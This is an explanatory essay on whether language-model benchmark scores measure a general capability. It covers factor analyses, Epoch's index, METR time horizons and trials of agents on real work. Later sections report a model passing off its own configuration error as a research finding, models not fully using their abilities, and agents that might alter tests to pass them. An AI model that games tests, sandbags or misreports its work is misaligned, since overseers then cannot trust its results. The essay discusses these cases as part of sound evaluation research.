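The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than one in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, the Stanford suite. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the three factors accounted for just over 80% of the variation: comprehension (33%), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%). These estimates are shaky because the study had almost as many tasks as models. The fit was also poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

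Their most telling result is that models with instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the text prediction factor (−0.50). If one ability determined every score, instruction tuning should go with higher scores on both factors or lower scores on both.

Ilić and Gignac had far more data, starting with 3,862 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard and removing near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. They had expected to find four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, but a factor model with those four abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible. In the version that fitted acceptably, one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation,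 and a weaker factor covered knowledge and reading. They also had to allow extra links between three pairs of similar tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more. The general factor may therefore partly reflect the format and content of a single benchmark. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow choice of tests could have strengthened the factor. They call the factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence", partly because none of the tests was spatial.

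Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had the more practical aim of predicting results on tasks outside the original set. They analysed the scores of 77 models without instruction tuning on eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

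They then fitted the relationship between the three components and performance on tasks such as unscrambling words, using 47 smaller models, many of which were close to guessing. They used this fit to predict how 30 larger models would do. The predictions were accurate, and better than predictions from model size or training computation. Forecasts they published in May 2024 also held for models released over the next few months. In a separate test, a relationship fitted only on weaker models predicted GPT-4's success at multi-step agent tasks from components based on simple benchmarks. These results are better evidence for a common ability than a high percentage of explained variation, because the components predicted performance on tasks that were not used to construct them.

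### How much of the factor is size

Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained in the same way, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The general factor might therefore be little more than a measure of scale. Kearns (2025) tested this idea in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, where construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

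The subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up properties in a list. Kearns then used an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's scores from the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The differences between the actual and predicted scores correlated at 0.48 on average.

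Parameter count therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves most of it unexplained. By a rough calculation, two tasks connected only by size would have a correlation equal to the product of their correlations with size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in a subtask's scores, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.35 to 0.72. Even two tasks at the top of that range would correlate at only 0.52, below the observed average correlation between tasks.

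But parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Training computation also depends on the amount of training text, which can differ tenfold between two models with 7 billion parameters. Some of the remaining 0.48 could come from differences in training data.

#### One factor or two?

In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks share, and the next explained 16%. Kearns compared this with a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores. In that model, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that size had created the illusion of a dominant factor.

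The thesis's own comparisons don't support this conclusion. The structured model differs from the ordinary one in two ways, because Kearns also transformed the scores. Apart from constants, the transformed score is

$$s'=\ln\frac{s-g}{1-s}$$

where s is the share of correct answers and g is the share that guessing would earn. This stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. On a task with two options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%. When Kearns applied the transformation but left out size, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. The transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference.

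Two large factors also don't rule out a general ability. The analysis allows the factors to correlate, so a higher-level general factor could still underlie them, like g in people. The factors may also sort tasks partly by difficulty. The first covers simple counting and lookup and improves in fairly small models, whereas the third covers long chains of events and appears mostly in the largest ones.

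#### Predicting a task from the others

Kearns also hid each subtask in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities relate to scores on the hidden subtask, and tried to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters alone | 3.56 |
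| Principal components of the other subtasks | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

The structured model predicted scores better than the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single subtask, on working out when someone was free to visit a place. Predictions from model size alone were the worst on all 19 subtasks, with an average error more than twice that of either alternative. A model's results on other tasks are therefore far more useful than its size for predicting how it will do on a new task of this kind.

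Model size and general ability are also compatible explanations. Good nutrition makes children's arms and legs longer, so adjusting for nutrition weakens the correlation between arm length and leg length, even though overall body size is real. Similarly, model size may raise a general ability, which then raises many scores. Adjusting for size would then remove part of that ability from the data. Kearns's study is observational, so it can't show which causal account is right.

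### Patterns that one number misses

The gaps between models' actual scores and those predicted from a single capability vary partly by developer, so they are not just noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component captures about half of the variation. Models that rank high on the second component are good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work, but relatively weak at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The top five on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the bottom five are all from OpenAI.

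This second component is only borderline significant. Epoch also estimated missing results from similar models and benchmarks, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without estimating any missing results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

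A single scale has a bigger problem when it includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index that includes human test-takers therefore uses four skills: abstract puzzles, science, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores better than a single scale does. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, so its developers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as other people at every skill. Even with such assumptions, four of ten runs of the software placed the human groups differently.

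Sometimes a second dimension is real but makes little practical difference. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models to 14,042 questions. They estimated one ability for science and mathematics subjects and another for all other subjects. The two abilities are distinguishable, because estimating them separately predicted held-out answers better than estimating a single ability. But they correlated at 0.965, and most models had nearly the same level on both. The exceptions include models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which was much stronger in science and mathematics.

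Paquin and Jain warn that 22% of the 50 best models overall fall out of the top 50 for science and mathematics. Most of this displacement comes from using fewer questions, so it is weaker evidence of a flaw in the total score than it seems. Random sets of the same number of questions displaced 14% of the top models. Sets of whole subjects chosen at random displaced 22%, the same as the science and mathematics questions.

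Safety benchmarks differ much more from one another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight of them and looked for common factors in the scores of the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well. They were how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

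Two of the tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, and both correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards models for answering requests that only look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused requests. A plain average of these benchmarks could therefore give the same score to a model that refuses nearly everything suspicious and one that refuses almost nothing. The benchmarks measure behaviour more than skill, so the result doesn't refute a general ability, but it does show that testing many models on many benchmarks doesn't always produce positive correlations.

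### A factor among models and the breadth of one model

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, and it can be strong even if none of them is versatile. Suppose every program in a group can play only chess and draughts, and those with more memory are better at both. Their scores in the two games will correlate strongly. Conversely, copies of one very versatile model all get the same scores, so there are no differences for a factor to explain.

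Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore propose a measure of generality for a single system. It requires tasks with known difficulties. Let ψ(h) be the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

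Its spread S and generality Γ are

$$S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

The integral inside the square root is larger when more of the successes are on difficult tasks. For a given capability, the spread is smallest when the system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing above it. The spread increases when the system fails easier tasks but solves harder ones. The table compares three invented systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

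| | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| System B | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| System C | 0% up to difficulty 5, then 100% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For system B, the integral of h × 0.5 from 0 to 10 is 25. Doubling it gives 50, subtracting the squared capability of 25 leaves 25, and the square root is 5. B might solve every task in half of the test's subjects and none in the rest. If the tasks are spread evenly over the difficulties, all three systems average 50%.

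Capability alone would be enough to compare perfectly general systems like A. A system with a capability of 6 would solve everything that one with a capability of 5 solves. For systems like B, the same one-point lead would not show which tasks the better system can solve.

The measure can distinguish how general each individual is from whether a single factor explains a group's results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes, and no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in their results. Yet some individuals were very general, and only 13% of people tended to do worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

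They also applied it to letter series from the C-test. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series and had high capability. But they were less general than most of the 48 human participants, because they failed on easy series that followed other rules.

The result depends on the difficulty scale. A language model that proves theorems but miscounts the letters in a word has low generality if the scale reflects what people find hard. If the scale reflects what other models find hard, counting letters might rank as difficult, and the same model would look more general. The measure would also depend on a group again, in this case the models used to set the scale. The C-test avoids this by calculating difficulty from the series itself, but nobody has a comparable calculation for office work or law.

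### Rival explanations

A general ability is one possible explanation for why results carry over to new tasks, as they did for Ruan and colleagues and for Kearns. It is also one possible explanation for why very different benchmarks have similar weights in Epoch's first component: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.27 for a set of games and 0.26 for the machine-learning test WeirdML.

One reason benchmark scores correlate is that the models come from different years. Suppose that in any given year, models' scores on two tests are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. If the average on both tests rises from 20 to 40 to 60 over three years, the correlation across all the models is 0.91. A model's score on one test would then predict its score on the other very well, but only because newer models score higher on both. Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates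 and training computation raise its correlations in this way. Its data for METR's time horizon, for example, run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5. Among models released around the same time, benchmarks are likely to agree less than the overall correlations suggest.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Models learn from much the same web text, and many open models are modified versions of a few originals. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models fall into 50 combinations of original family and size. If one family learned from more and better text on every subject, all the models derived from it would do well on most benchmarks, and each would be counted as separate evidence for a common factor.

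Scores may also correlate because the benchmarks are similar. Kearns's subtasks were all multiple-choice, so a model that handles this format well scores higher on every subtask. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the quantity behind Epoch's index as a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks", which it distinguishes from capability itself. Shared subject matter is probably not the main cause in Epoch's data, because benchmarks from different categories correlate only slightly less than benchmarks from the same category. A shared format or question style could still raise both sets of correlations.

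Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent case, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all the skills at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result, which Epoch takes as slight evidence for the contingent case. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, though this training might also improve other skills.

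Epoch suggests testing the two possibilities with a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training data. If general capability still predicted the results, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, giving only one extra mathematics data, and comparing them on law and programming. If the copy with the extra data improved in all three subjects, that would point to a shared ability.

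The answer matters for forecasting with an index. In the deep case, a rising score is a reason to expect progress even on tasks that nobody has tested or trained for. In the contingent case, progress could still be fast and broad, but only on skills for which developers keep buying data and computation.

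## Whether aggregate scores track the ability to achieve goals

Buyers and forecasters need to know whether a model with a higher score gets more done, and they can learn this without knowing why benchmark scores rise together. Statistics alone would be enough if the benchmark tasks were a random sample of all the tasks that matter, because a model's average on the sample would then estimate its average on the rest, regardless of how the model works internally.

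### What random tasks would prove

Suppose an office has 100,000 jobs to do, and a model's success rate varies from job to job with a standard deviation of 30 points. An evaluator draws 100 jobs at random and finds an average success rate of 62%. The average over all 100,000 jobs is very likely within 6 points of 62%. The estimate is equally reliable whether the model is a bundle of special-purpose programs or a versatile learner.

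Benchmarks usually contain many questions of the same kind, which changes the calculation. With n kinds of task and m questions of each kind, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{tasks}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2}{nm}}$$

The first σ is how much the model's success rate varies between kinds of task, and the second is how much individual answers vary within a kind. With nine tests of 1,000 questions each, a first σ of 20 points and a second of 50, the first term alone gives an error of 6.7 points and the second alone gives 0.5. Adding a tenth test would reduce the error more than adding a million questions to the existing nine.

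Benchmark tasks are not a random sample of real work, so a model's aggregate score can differ from its success rate at work. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of tasks that a computer can grade and 40% of the others. If gradable tasks make up 80% of a benchmark but only 40% of real work, the model scores 80% on the benchmark and succeeds at 60% of real work. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would reduce the random error in the score but would not close this 20-point gap.

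### Can generality do without intelligence?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to stop asking how intelligent a model is and measure its generality instead. They define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks Q:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here f is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1. They contrast generality with two other assumptions. "Stability" means that a fixed set of benchmark tasks stays representative. "Realism" means that performance comes from an underlying property of the model, described by a list of numbers, which each task draws on in its own way. They argue that evaluation requires generality but not stability or realism.

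Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises the average over all three games and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", which they argue no finite list of numbers can capture because the games' demands conflict.

The example proves less than intended. The first engineer succeeds because someone supplied the full list of games, but AI evaluators have no complete list of tasks. The third engineer needs only three numbers, the robot's skill at each game. Realism in this loose form fits any results on a finite set of tasks, so it doesn't support the disputed claim that one number, or very few, is enough.

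Dhar and colleagues are right that the definition of generality doesn't presuppose intelligence. An average over a stated distribution of tasks is meaningful even if models have no common ability. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an average of this kind, with simplicity setting the distribution. But existing benchmarks aren't a random sample of tasks, so estimating the average from them requires assuming that success on the tested tasks carries over to the others. A general ability would justify this assumption, and so might overlapping skills or training data that covers both tested and untested tasks.

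They also weaken their definition a few paragraphs later by conceding that a mean doesn't show which tasks a model fails. They therefore add Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality, which needs a difficulty scale as well as a distribution. Their sampling theorem has a gap too. They state that the error shrinks with the total number of questions, but their derivation drops the term for variation between tasks, which accounted for nearly all of the error in the example of nine tests.

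### Difficulty in human working time

METR uses human working time as its difficulty scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer.
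4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In symbols, an agent with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

$$P=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where σ is the S-curve from Epoch's index and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented β of 0.6 and a horizon of 4 hours, the agent completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 48 minutes.

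The horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long an agent can run by itself. When agents complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than a person. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each step depends on earlier ones. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

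A 50% success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports Stanford HAI's finding that agents failed about a third of attempts on structured benchmarks. If those failures always fell on the same tasks, a firm could give those tasks to people, but if they were scattered, somebody would have to check all the agents' work.

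Horizons have grown very quickly:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months over the previous six years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months by November 2026 and also gives the figure for Astra.

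The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with that set. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The larger set included 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The November update added much longer tasks.

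The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

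A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and estimates the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line through the horizons counts both as the same amount of progress.

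### How well an index predicts the horizon

Ho and colleagues compared METR's time horizons with their own capability scores, the forerunner of Epoch's index. They randomly selected about 60% of the models that had both measurements, fitted a straight line from capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, which means that the capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

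Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. Two benchmarks, including the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. SWE-bench Verified is close to METR's own tasks, so its negative R² is surprising and probably reflects how unreliable these small samples are.

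The comparison favours the aggregate, but by less than the figures of 0.85 and 0.62 suggest. Six benchmarks did better than the aggregate, though each was compared on at most 13 models. Ho and colleagues describe 13 as about half the number available for the aggregate, so the aggregate had roughly 26, about ten of which were for validation.

Their fitted line is

$$\text{time horizon}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

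with C as the model's capability. Read in minutes, it gives GPT-5 about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress of 0.55 capability units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling every 4.1 months. The main text of the paper says about 5 months and a footnote about 4. The formula supports the footnote.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, allows a rough check. Its index score of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's, or about 0.67 units on the older scale. The formula then predicts a horizon of 36 hours, close to the work week METR found. Ho and colleagues fitted the line before Astra or METR's newest tasks existed. The match is partly luck, since Epoch has refitted its index and "about a work week" is a loose figure, but a prediction wrong by a factor of ten would have been strong evidence against the index.

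This agreement may mean less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, both quantities rise with a model's release date, which alone could produce a strong correlation. The data can't yet show whether they also agree among models of the same age. Under the formula, two models 2 index points apart should differ in horizon by about 36%, which is well within METR's margin of error. Second, both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade, so the agreement is no evidence about other kinds of work.

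### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

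Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis.

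In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including the two at the top of its index. None met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The index may still rank models correctly. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October and also on Epoch's own work. But the index doesn't give the level at which work becomes acceptable. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement it gets everything right in 1.3% of jobs, at 90% in 35%, and at 97% in 74%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern is likely to be similar. Scores would rise for a long time while people still had to redo the work, and then the work would quickly become acceptable.

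Epoch has already removed one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models pass them means the test will always seem to show models failing, so the removed tasks are as informative as the scores on the rest.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from METR's assessment of Anthropic that a similar jump occurred, with a moderate rise in index score accompanying a large rise in the amount of useful AI research the models did. The inference is based on one company's recent history, not a measurement. If it is right, a one-point gain near the current level reflects a larger increase in what models accomplish than an earlier one-point gain did, so accomplishments could rise steeply even while the index rises at a constant rate.

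The industry benchmark GDPx has 206 professional tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Lee had found the same relative weakness in its predecessor using Epoch's data. A weakness that appears in two sets of tasks from different sources is probably real.

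#### What agents do inside a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from companies that record how well their own agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Index scores rose over the same months, although the higher completion rate may partly reflect researchers becoming better at choosing what to delegate.

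The average combines very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. A team that spends four-fifths of its time on the checks and the rest on inference code would see a 68% success rate. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be 36%. An index would probably count both activities as technical computer work.

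If agents complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is perhaps two or three hours, much shorter than METR's week-long horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded for the same models and 41 times as long as those Google recorded. It also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

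Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure. METR's professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an employee would, while a researcher's estimate of "two hours" assumes familiarity with the code. METR's tasks also have clear measures of success. Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the β of 0.6 used earlier, that shortens the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length.

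Such corrections could plausibly explain a factor of ten or more between them, but that doesn't make the index more reliable for predicting results at work, since real work includes impossible requests and unwritten context. METR gives the same warning, having found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

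Success may also depend on human help that the headline figure leaves out. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown, so OpenAI could not say how much of the increase came from agents.

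The best test would relate an index to outcomes across many companies and models, but few studies do this. OpenAI publishes its own version of the Epoch index, but lists it as an output of its research, alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. This treats the index as a result to be explained, so it provides no evidence that index points predict anything else.

### Goals that no test covers

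An index gives zero weight to any goal that nobody has written a test for. For example, there is no quick, automatic way to check whether a research direction is promising, and it may take years to find out.

METR's November update tried to test some of this. Besides asking models to design evaluations, METR had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Tests like these are slow and expensive because people have to judge the answers, so even METR often has to rely on less evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on one exercise in training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

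Most benchmarks also start every task from scratch, so they can't show whether a system learns over weeks. Suppose one assistant completes 60% of its tasks every day, while another starts at 50% and improves by one percentage point each working day. A benchmark that tests both on the first day scores the first 10 points higher. Over the first 30 working days, however, the second completes 64.5% of its tasks, so an employer would prefer it despite its lower score. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, both of which its tasks deliberately exclude.

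#### Ability and inclination

A model may fail to achieve a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully try, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish between the two. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these causes using simulated block-building tasks. They first tested component skills, such as measuring a block's height, and used the results to predict how well each model would do on the full task if it made full use of those skills. They measured a model's lack of goal-directedness by how far it fell short of that prediction.

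Suppose a model has the measuring and stacking skills to build a 30-centimetre tower, but it measures each block only once, accepts a rough answer and builds a 24-centimetre tower. A second model has weaker skills and also builds a 24-centimetre tower, which is the tallest it can build. The two models get the same score, but better instructions or further training might improve the first model's result considerably without adding any new skill.

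Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities, and that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the shortfall may have changed. An ordinary benchmark score reflects both a model's ability and how fully the model uses it. That is roughly right for a buyer, who cares about what the model will do, but the score may understate what the model could do if it fully used its abilities, which is what someone assessing danger needs to know.

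A model can also raise its score without achieving the goal. An agent told to make a program pass its tests, for example, might alter the tests. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such cases in its runs, then has people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. An index that combines results from many sources depends on each source to check for this too.

### Training for the component tests

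Contamination means that a model has met the test questions, or their answers, during training. If a model has memorised a share k of the questions and would answer a share a of the rest correctly, its score is

$$s=k+(1-k)\,a$$

A model with a true success rate of 60% scores 70% on a test if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions. The memorised answers add ten points but don't help the model with tasks outside the test.

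Developers can also train a model on many new tasks of the same type as the benchmark's, without using any of its questions. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The model does get better at that type of task, but an index uses the type to represent a much wider range of work, at which the model may not have improved at all.

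An evaluator can detect contamination by using new questions, but not this kind of targeting. If both models answer new questions in the old format, the one that memorised answers drops from 70% to 60%, while the one that practised the format still scores 70%. To detect targeting, the evaluator needs a type of task that developers haven't prepared for. Such a task works properly only once, because developers know what to practise after the first results come out. This is one reason the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is hard to interpret.

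Both practices are harder when a test's questions or answers are private, as is now the case for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. Keeping questions private takes care, because anyone who runs a model on another company's computers has to send that company the questions. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it looks for a host that doesn't store the data. A developer can still learn a private test's general format from its description and train a model for that format.

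Secrecy can hide errors in benchmarks, and such errors are common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.
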